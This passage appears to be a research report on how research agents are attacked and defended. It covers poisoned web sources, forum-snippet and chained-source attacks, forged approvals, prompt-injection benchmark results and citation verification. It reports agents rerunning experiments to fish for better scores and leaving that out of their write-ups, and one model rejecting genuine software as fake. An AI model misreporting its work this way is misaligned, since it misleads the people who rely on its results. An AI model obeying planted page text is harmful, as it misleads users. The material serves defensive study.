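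Most research questions need free-text answers, where "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG handles this by extracting keywords from each answer, counting each keyword once per answer, and giving the model only the common ones for its final response. On questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% were certified. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no guarantee. In tests with attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

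Reducing pages to keywords loses detail, which makes the method a poor fit for long reports. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, measured this loss on a task of writing short biographies. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary system scored 81 out of 100, RobustRAG scored 61 and their own system scored 80. Like RobustRAG, their system answers from each page separately, but it then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the model those pages in full. Ties go to the set with higher-ranked pages. When the researchers planted an instruction in the last of ten pages, the ordinary system's score fell to 10, while theirs fell only to 79.

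Shen and colleagues assume that a planted page will contradict the honest ones. That is reasonable if the question has one right answer, but a sentence that adds another restaurant to a list of recommendations contradicts nothing. RobustRAG would probably drop the extra restaurant because only one page mentions it. It would also drop a real discovery reported by only one page, and such discoveries are a large part of why people use research agents.

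Both methods count pages, so an attacker who controls most of the results can still determine the outcome. A research agent would do better to give each independent origin one vote and use source classes to decide which votes count. Nobody seems to have tested that combination on a full research agent.

### One comment, many reports

The strongest evidence for classifying sources comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on WARP, their attack on user-generated pages. They ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, through three open-source research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), all using GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on eight platforms where the public can write, and most of those were on Reddit.

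The agents also often retrieved the same pages for different questions. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topic groups had a user-generated page that came up for more than one question, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products. A single comment on such a page can therefore reach many users.

For each topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that each agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words to its search snippet to promote an invented product or business. The results depend on whether one counts all runs or only those in which the search returned the altered snippet, which the paper calls exposure.

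| Result with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the promoted item, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the promoted item, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract describes 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat that description. The tables show that it is the share of exposed runs in which the report named the promoted item, as the paper's introduction correctly says. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the page and 22–37% named the item. The overall rate is a product:

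P(named) = P(exposed) × P(named, given exposed)

For STORM, this is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37%. No report named the item unless the search had returned the altered snippet, so a defender can lower the overall rate by reducing either factor. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised exposure to 66–88% and the overall rate to 33–46%.

The attack also worked when the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. With three altered pages, reports named the item in 30–53% of exposed runs and 18–31% of all runs. The abstract describes this test, too, as measuring citations, and calls it an attack on an entire subreddit.

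The attack's success varied with the subject. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45–100% of exposed runs, depending on the agent, compared with 0–30% for an invented cryptocurrency investment. For two groups of questions about dietary supplements, the attack almost never reached the agent, because few user-generated pages came up repeatedly.

That did not make supplements safe. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit recognised that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there and changed their practices. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions based on posts from similar forums through Co-STORM. The altered text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

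The researchers picked their targets from the agents' own search records, which made the attack easier, since a real attacker would have to guess the targets from ordinary searches. But they also made it harder by putting the planted text at the end of the page, where an agent is least likely to use it. They did not test whether moderators would remove such comments before a search engine indexed them, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model.

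The researchers could not attack commercial agents without posting false claims on the live web, so they only examined which pages those agents cited. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages than it cited. Still, the difference suggests that a developer can build a research agent that rarely cites user-generated pages.

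### What it costs to leave out public pages

Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest rule, blocking the eight platforms completely. This stops any attack that depends on them. Co-STORM then used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it didn't search for replacements. An AI judge's average score for its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how much its sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

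The paper describes this as a loss of quality, but the measured loss is very small. Zhang and colleagues say their measures may miss what matters, because the judge's scores mainly reflect how well the model writes. A report about cancelling a contract could read just as well without the forum post in which a customer explains what worked. The test covered one agent, and the block would not cover smaller forums and personal blogs.

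The researchers had less success when they kept the platforms and tried to filter out the planted text. One common filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. The planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so this filter would tend to discard the genuine posts. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. Asking a model to screen each user-generated snippet would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, but the researchers did not measure how many planted snippets it would catch.

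A class rule is a compromise between blocking these pages and trusting them. In the compression example, the agent could read the forum post, learn that the little-known library exists, and look for its documentation and an independent benchmark. If it found neither, it would not recommend the library. Zscaler's test suggests that the rule works best when the agent looks for a better source, since no model accepted the fake DeBank site when it also had the real one.

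The compromise is imperfect because institutions can be wrong or have interests of their own, and Schuster and colleagues note that people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official account. Patients on a forum may describe a side effect long before a regulator records it, so a report should be able to include such accounts, labeled as unconfirmed.

The other weakness is that even a lead can influence the agent's later searches, as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. The agent should therefore apply the class when it plans its next search as well as when it writes the report. For example, it could search for all compression libraries that meet the engineer's needs instead of only the one in the forum post.

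## Flagging performance claims that lack support

Reputable publishers limit who can write their pages, but they also publish weak claims. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) includes a table of AI systems that help with research, which lists "84% cost reduction" under Agent Laboratory's key capability. Neither the table nor the text about the system gives the original cost. An agent could correctly classify this source as a scholarly paper and still pass on a number that nobody can use.

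Performance figures need a separate check because they often decide a choice, such as when two libraries both do the job and one is described as "40% faster". That phrase can mean two things. If the library processes 40% more data per second, a job that took 100 seconds takes about 71. If it cuts the time by 40%, the job takes 60 seconds and the library processes 67% more data per second. The blog post *An apple picking model for AI R and D* avoids this ambiguity by reporting that a new training technique cut a small language model's training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, which is 21% less time or 26% more speed.

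Choosing a model is no easier. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with a record score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, only 0.8 points above GPT-5.5, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. On an ARC reasoning test, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers changed only the software around it, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The official software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. An agent that compares two scores without knowing how the testers ran each model may mistake a difference in software for a difference between the models.

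### What to record about a claim

A claim record is a short structured note of the evidence for a performance figure. Six fields are enough for most software, models and methods. The table shows these fields for the forum post from the compression example and for the *lzbench* results.

| Field | Forum post: "40% faster" | *lzbench*: speed of zstd |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Unclear; perhaps compression, perhaps decompression | Megabytes compressed per second |
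| Test and version | None given | Named test files and program version |
| Baseline | An unnamed library | Other libraries on the same files |
| Hardware or sample | None given | Processor, clock speed, operating system and compiler |
| Tester | An anonymous account | The benchmark's publisher |
| Code or data | None | Open-source program that anyone can run |

For a speed claim, the first field should also include the quality of the result, since a library can gain speed by compressing less. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test that does this well. The goal is to train a neural network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, as quickly as possible on a single A100 graphics processor, so a faster run that reaches only 90% doesn't count.

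Many published performance claims omit details needed to evaluate them. aicentral.blog's *Self-Improvement* repeats the claim that an AI-written compiler runs 1.61 times faster than the existing one "on real-world codebases". The baseline is clear, but the post doesn't identify the codebases or the machine. It adds that the new compiler passes all 181,711 tests its developer carried over, which is good evidence that it works but doesn't support the speed claim.

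### From a sentence to a decision

The agent can then treat each claim in six steps.

1. Extract the claim. A prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, contains a usable rule: a sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact, result, number, comparison or attribution, but not if it is a transition or sums up claims that already have one. A sentence with two claims becomes two entries.
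2. Check that the cited page contains it, including the number and its conditions. This doesn't require a large model. Small verifiers such as MiniCheck and HHEM match large ones at a fraction of the cost, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026).
3. Look for the evidence and fill in the record. If the page only repeats a figure, the agent follows it back to whoever measured it.
4. Separate the claimant's own results from those of people who ran the test themselves. Ten articles based on one press release still amount to one measurement, for the same reason that copies add nothing to the odds in Bayes' rule.
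5. Search for contrary results. The query should name the task as well as the product, or the search will mostly return the product's admirers.
6. Assign a status, which determines what the agent may do.

| Status | What the agent has found | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | An independent tester repeated the measurement with a similar result | Base a recommendation on it, for similar conditions |
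| Measured once | A complete record from a single tester | Recommend a trial, and name the tester and conditions |
| Asserted | A figure with no test behind it | Treat it as a lead and leave the number out of any comparison |
| Contradicted | A comparable measurement that disagrees | Report both results and how the tests differed; don't choose on this basis |

Some claims will fit two rows because one team reproduced a result and another failed to. These claims should count as contradicted until a difference in the tests explains the disagreement. However, a contrary result must have its own record, or a competitor could discredit a sound benchmark by posting a bare denial.

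Real cases can also fall between rows. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an AI-written program for graphics processors that beat the best human versions by over 15%. The engineers who had set the task called the result "legit". Their judgment is stronger evidence than the developers' word, but to call the claim replicated, the agent would need to know whether the engineers ran the program or only read it.

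The first two steps are established methods with published definitions and existing tools. Asking who has repeated a result, and who has tried and failed, is ordinary scientific practice. The six-field record, the four statuses and the decisions attached to them are this report's own synthesis. Nobody has tested them as a whole, so it is unknown how often a model would assign the wrong status.

### The compression library again

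The forum post claims that a little-known library exists and that it is "40% faster". A report that repeated the second claim with a link to the post would pass step 2. At step 3 the agent finds nothing to enter, so the claim's status is "asserted". The post doesn't name the rival library. Even if it were zstd, whose speed in *lzbench* ranges from about 2 to 573 megabytes per second, "40% faster" could mean anything from about 2.8 to 802.

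Suppose the agent then finds the library's project page, where the developers publish code and a table showing that the library beats zstd at one setting on two files. This is a different, narrower claim, and its status is "measured once". The table supports the forum post's claim only if the post's author meant the same test.

The *lzbench* figures also count as measured once until the agent finds somebody else's run. They are still the better basis for a choice, because they cover many libraries under the same conditions, with no obvious bias towards any of them. The agent would therefore suggest zstd at a stated compression level, subject to a trial on a sample of the company's logs. The engineer could include the little-known library in that trial, but on an isolated machine without the storage key, because the test would run a stranger's code.

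### How often citations fail

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two measures that researchers still use to check citations:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need support

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their sentence on their own. P is the number of citations that each support part of a sentence, counted only when no single citation supports the whole sentence but together they do. Citing every page on the web would give perfect recall but very low precision.

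Human reviewers applied these measures to four search assistants of early 2023, including Bing Chat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that the assistants' citations were often accurate because the assistants copied text from the cited pages, including text that had little to do with the question.

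Newer models still cite pages that don't support their claims. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, fetched the cited pages and asked an AI judge whether each page supported the claim. For the leading companies' models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on the right subject. The share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

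These figures probably somewhat understate how well the citations support the claims. The software attached a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may have applied to only some of them. It also judged each citation alone, so two pages that support a claim only in combination would both fail. For the same reasons, the results can't establish whether citations have got better or worse since 2023.

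The effect of longer research is harder to dismiss, because the method stayed the same. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only checked that a few links opened would not notice the problem.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, investigated where the errors arise. In many research systems, one agent summarises pages, another writes notes from the summaries and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had been given. In three leading open-source systems, agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62% for summaries that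 combined several documents and 71% for the notes based on them.

Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations. Hirsch and colleagues traced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, and about 31% of those were statements with no support in its material. An AI judge sorted the errors and agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it the original passages instead of the notes raised citation recall by 5%. A pipeline should likewise fill in claim records while the model is reading a single page, and keep the original passage with each record.

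### References that never existed

Some citations lead to no page at all. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses that ten models and agents had cited. Depending on the model, 5–18% didn't work. The researchers looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and treated it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this test, 3–13% of all the addresses had probably never existed.

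The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search assistants, but almost all of the difference came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, and most of its dead links were real pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, which seems doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

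Dead links are the easiest failure to fix. When researchers gave three models a tool that checks whether a URL works, the share of dead links in their answers fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing URLs it had already flagged. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors also left 10–20% of URLs unclassified.

Luo and colleagues count invented references alongside attacks because the two cause the same harm and the same defences work against both. An engineer who follows a benchmark link to a missing page can't tell whether a promoter or the model made up the result.

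### Accurate citations of false pages

A citation check proves only that a report agrees with its source, which may be wrong. The sentence "A forum user calls the library 40% faster" would score perfectly on citation recall and precision even if the user were wrong. Two groups have measured what happens when the source page is false.

For *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 test cases in which an ordinary question returned genuine search results plus one unreliable page. The unreliable pages contained misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful material or injected instructions. When GPT-4.1-mini answered directly from the results, it gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of runs. The rate was 77.8% when the model could run its own searches and 57.4% in a simple deep research system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own searches had the lowest rate, 4.6%.

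Misinformation was the most effective type. When GPT-5 ran its own searches, it obeyed none of the injected instructions but was still vulnerable to other kinds of page. The high rates overstate the everyday danger, since the researchers kept only cases that had already misled a small model in a trial run, and all the models date from 2025.

Dong and colleagues also tested some remedies, and the results favour checking pages in a separate step. A reminder that websites may be unreliable did little. Using GPT-4.1-mini to screen the results first cut the attack success rate by about half, even though it caught only 44% of the bad pages. The same model could often identify a bad page when that was its only task, yet it relied on such pages when answering a question. It also usually stopped searching early, and making it use all nine of its permitted searches cut the rate from 74% to 37%.

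Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) focused on false recommendations in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* In their test, SearchGEO, a search agent looks for products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and planted search results promote a particular brand. They ran the same agent with 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the brand in 31.4% of attacks, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The average was 13.4%.

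The choice of model mattered most, but the type of attack also made a large difference. Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average. The most successful attack, at 37.2%, chained together a page that looked like an institution's, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both. Every citation in such a chain is accurate, so the agent would not discover that the claim has a single source until step 3 of the procedure, when it traces the claim to its origin.

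With Gemini 3 Flash, one planted source succeeded in 39% of cases, two different ones in 55% and three in 77%. Showing the same source three times made no difference. Schuster and colleagues had found that repetition alone could sway models on multiple-choice questions, so the effect of repetition seems to depend on the task.

In 15% of the cases where the chain failed to win an endorsement, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's aim. When models rated the credibility of their own manipulated answers about consumer technology, they gave an average of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside judge that didn't know about the attack gave 0.30. A model other than the one that wrote the report should therefore assign the statuses.

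Chen and colleagues also tested advice that leads directly to an installation by planting three sources for an invented add-on to OpenClaw, an agent framework. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the add-on and printed the install command in all ten scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but in eight of the ten scenarios with no attack, it also rejected OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons as fake or unsafe. An agent that can only endorse or refuse will make one of these mistakes. The status "asserted" would let it mention the add-on but withhold the command.

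SearchGEO assumes that the planted pages reach the search results, which a real attacker would have to arrange. Companies now sell this as a service, and *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) identified 13 that offer visibility in AI answers. Eleven write or rewrite content for customers, and three place it on public or media platforms. The researchers bought one low-cost service and traced it from payment to a citation in AI search.

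### Agents that oversell their own research

Even a good source can overstate performance when no attacker is involved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a better way to train language models. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours, and the target was a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

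Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both struggled, then reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Reporting only the best run can greatly inflate a score. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. The hardware-or-sample field should therefore include the number of runs and whether the figure is their average or the best.

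Sol's method achieved a small but real gain, which on a generous reading was 35% of the human method's improvement. But it also made training much slower, and when Epoch's researchers compared the two methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. The write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work that the models had drawn on. None of this was strictly false, so most of it would have passed a citation check.

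Reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) saw similar faults. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the reviewers complained of unsupported conclusions and of results that seemed to depend on choices made after the fact. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

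The study also offers some evidence on whether models notice overstated results. The agents had AI tools review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. On one paper, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in ten rounds, though it was milder than the humans. The agents gave most weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. A favourable AI review quoted in a paper is therefore poor support for the paper's claims. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI review tool, cannot be trusted on its own. It found three kinds of failure by giving reviewers the project's working files as well as the paper.

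Cautious wording is not a reliable sign of quality either. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own account of the study, reports that the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction. One reviewer found the prose so hedged that it often hid what the agents had done. A program that judged the agents' papers by tone might have rated them as careful, but caveats would not fill an empty field in the claim record.

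## Does resistance hold when an attacker keeps trying?

Companies that train models to resist prompt injection have reported quickly improving results. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own browsing test, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its optimism mainly on the browsing result.

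Newer models seem to have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released that September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but adds that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 97.13% robustness to indirect injection and 99.99% to direct injection.

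The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases (Schneier, 2026, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). Before deciding how much power to give a research agent, a developer needs to know which cases the tests covered and how hard the attackers tried.

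### What the best figures measure

Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several model developers. Contestants first looked for attacks in 28 scenarios where success would cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. Gray Swan and its partners then picked 1,130 successful attacks that worked across several models, and testers now run these on each new model. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from a company other than Anthropic, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but the other companies' models may have had some.

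However, the competitors did not test these attacks on Opus 5 while writing them. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also runs tests in which attackers refine their attacks. The table shows the results for Opus 5 when it reasons before answering.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios lost, no safeguards | Scenarios lost, with safeguards |
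|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

No attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios when Opus 5 ran with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode. One part screens what the model reads, and another blocks dangerous tool calls. The result therefore supports limiting what an agent can do as well as training it to resist attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browsing agents encounter, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

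SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a summary of a post by Willison, also describes an attack on Anthropic's programming agent that reportedly got past auto mode 80% of the time. The attack on Claude Code that Constantin reported had the same success rate.

A model's resistance in one setting is a poor predictor of its resistance in another. Mythos 5 was almost as robust as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, but without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded in 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios. Sonnet 5 had a higher benchmark rate than both, at 5.9%, but attacks on it succeeded in only 9 browsing scenarios. The browsing figures are the most relevant to a research agent.

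Comparing companies is even harder. For models released by spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic reported how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google reported no prompt injection figures for its Gemini 3 models.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

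### From one attempt to many

Testers report attack success in three ways. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The multi-attempt rate is the chance that at least one attempt in a series succeeds. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once, so it rises with the number of attempts the testers allow.

A simple formula connects them. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

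P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.5%, an attacker has a 63% chance of success within 200 attempts. The table compares the formula's predictions with reported results for several models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat. Anthropic reported the rest.

| Model and test | Per-attempt rate | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
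|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
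| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |

The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every row. Rounding explains some of the gap for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, where a per-attempt rate anywhere between 0.15% and 0.25% would appear as 0.2%. Rounding can't explain the larger gaps.

The computer-use test shows what happened. Attackers made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5, and about 15 succeeded, all in one scenario. In that scenario, the success rate was about 7.5% per attempt, and in the other 13 it was zero. The 0.54% average describes none of them. Averaging over scenarios of unequal difficulty always pushes the formula's prediction too high:

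average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

where pᵢ is the rate in scenario i and p̄ is the average rate. This holds even when the attempts within each scenario are independent, so a gap does not by itself prove that attempts depend on one another.

If an attacker rewords one trick ten times and the model resists that trick, the ten failed attempts are little more informative than one. Further attempts may therefore achieve nothing in scenarios where the model's resistance is strong, which is good for defenders.

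The result is less reassuring for anyone whose agent resembles the weak scenario. At 7.5% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Developers therefore need to know which scenarios attacks succeeded in, as well as how many, and a single average doesn't show this.

### A public contest with prize money

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which people attacked 13 models. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. In each, the attacker could insert text in one place, such as an email or a web page. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and then give its user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario,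 an agent checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies.

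Dziemian and colleagues also plotted successes against attempts and found nearly straight lines for all the models, meaning that the attackers as a group kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate. The plots are weaker evidence about any one attacker, because participants could switch between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

The contest was easier than a real attack because participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker gets only one turn with the agent. They did not study attackers who respond to what the agent does and escalate over several turns.

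There is no comparable public result for Opus 5 yet. Anthropic used to report how its latest model performed in a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the July figures.

### Attackers who rewrite after each failure

Defences that stop known attacks have often failed against attackers who adjust to them. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%. Anthropic cites the same paper to explain why it no longer relies on fixed benchmarks alone.

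In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant in 150 scenarios in which the user had asked only for a summary. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. Ordinary messages that claimed some authority for a reply succeeded in 0.67% of cases. They then gave an attacker model the assistant's instructions and let it revise its email after each failure, up to 15 times in each of three runs. This attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

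Here the formula underestimates the attacker's chances instead. At 0.67% per attempt, it gives only a 26% chance of at least one success in 45 attempts. An adaptive attacker does better because p changes between attempts. The attacker learns from each failure what the assistant objected to and writes the next email to supply what was missing.

Most of the gain came from knowing what kind of deception to try rather than from persistence, since the attacker's first email already succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The successful emails usually made a stranger's claim look like something the user had said. In one example, the assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the original message as an injection but accepted the same claim of authority in a revised message. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models. Gemini 3 Pro fell for them in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4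 in 63.3%.

These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's. Sending an unrequested reply is usually much less harmful than deleting files, and a model may reasonably resist it less. All the models are older than Opus 5. A developer could also have prevented every one of these successful attacks by withholding the email tool whenever the user asks only for a summary.

### When a forged approval looks like a real one

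Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think such failures are more than a gap in training. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test result may go to a doctor but not to an employer. The norm that applies depends on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass.

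The researchers extend this from sharing information to any action. For example, an email asking for a travel refund may state that the head of department has approved it. If the email is fraudulent, the problem is the false claim of approval, since a genuine email would contain the same request.

They argue that an attacker can always falsify one of the five things that would make the action appropriate. An agent that acts on unverified claims will obey some attackers, but one that rejects them all will ignore genuine approvals. Even when all five are correct, an attacker can invent reasons why acting would serve the user, such as a client who is about to leave.

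The formal version compares two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has forged the context. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, q, in both. So

P(attack succeeds) + P(legitimate action blocked) = q + (1 − q) = 1

If an agent can't tell forged approvals from genuine ones and acts on 10% of them, it stops 90% of the forgeries but also ignores 90% of the genuine approvals. More training can change how often the agent acts, but it can't reduce the sum of the two error rates, which are the share of forgeries it acts on and the share of genuine approvals it ignores.

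The proof is sound but establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show that two such situations always exist. An agent may be able to tell them apart by checking for a signed message, looking at the company's records or asking the user. The researchers reply that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each check covers only some, and they expect the problem to grow as agents work with less supervision.

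How much the argument matters also depends on how often the agent needs the action for legitimate work. The agent choosing a compression library never needs to put the storage key in a web address, so a rule against doing so blocks nothing useful. Ordinary software can enforce that rule regardless of what text a page contains. But a rule against following a stranger's installation guide would block useful work, as CaMeL's fixed plans did in AgentDyn.

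The paper's other experiments give mixed support to its case against current defences. Two versions of the screening model Prompt Guard could not tell emails that asserted an authority from nearly identical ones that didn't, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the models were given only the email, not what the user had authorised, and neither kind of email contained the wording they were built to detect, so the test mostly confirms a known limit.

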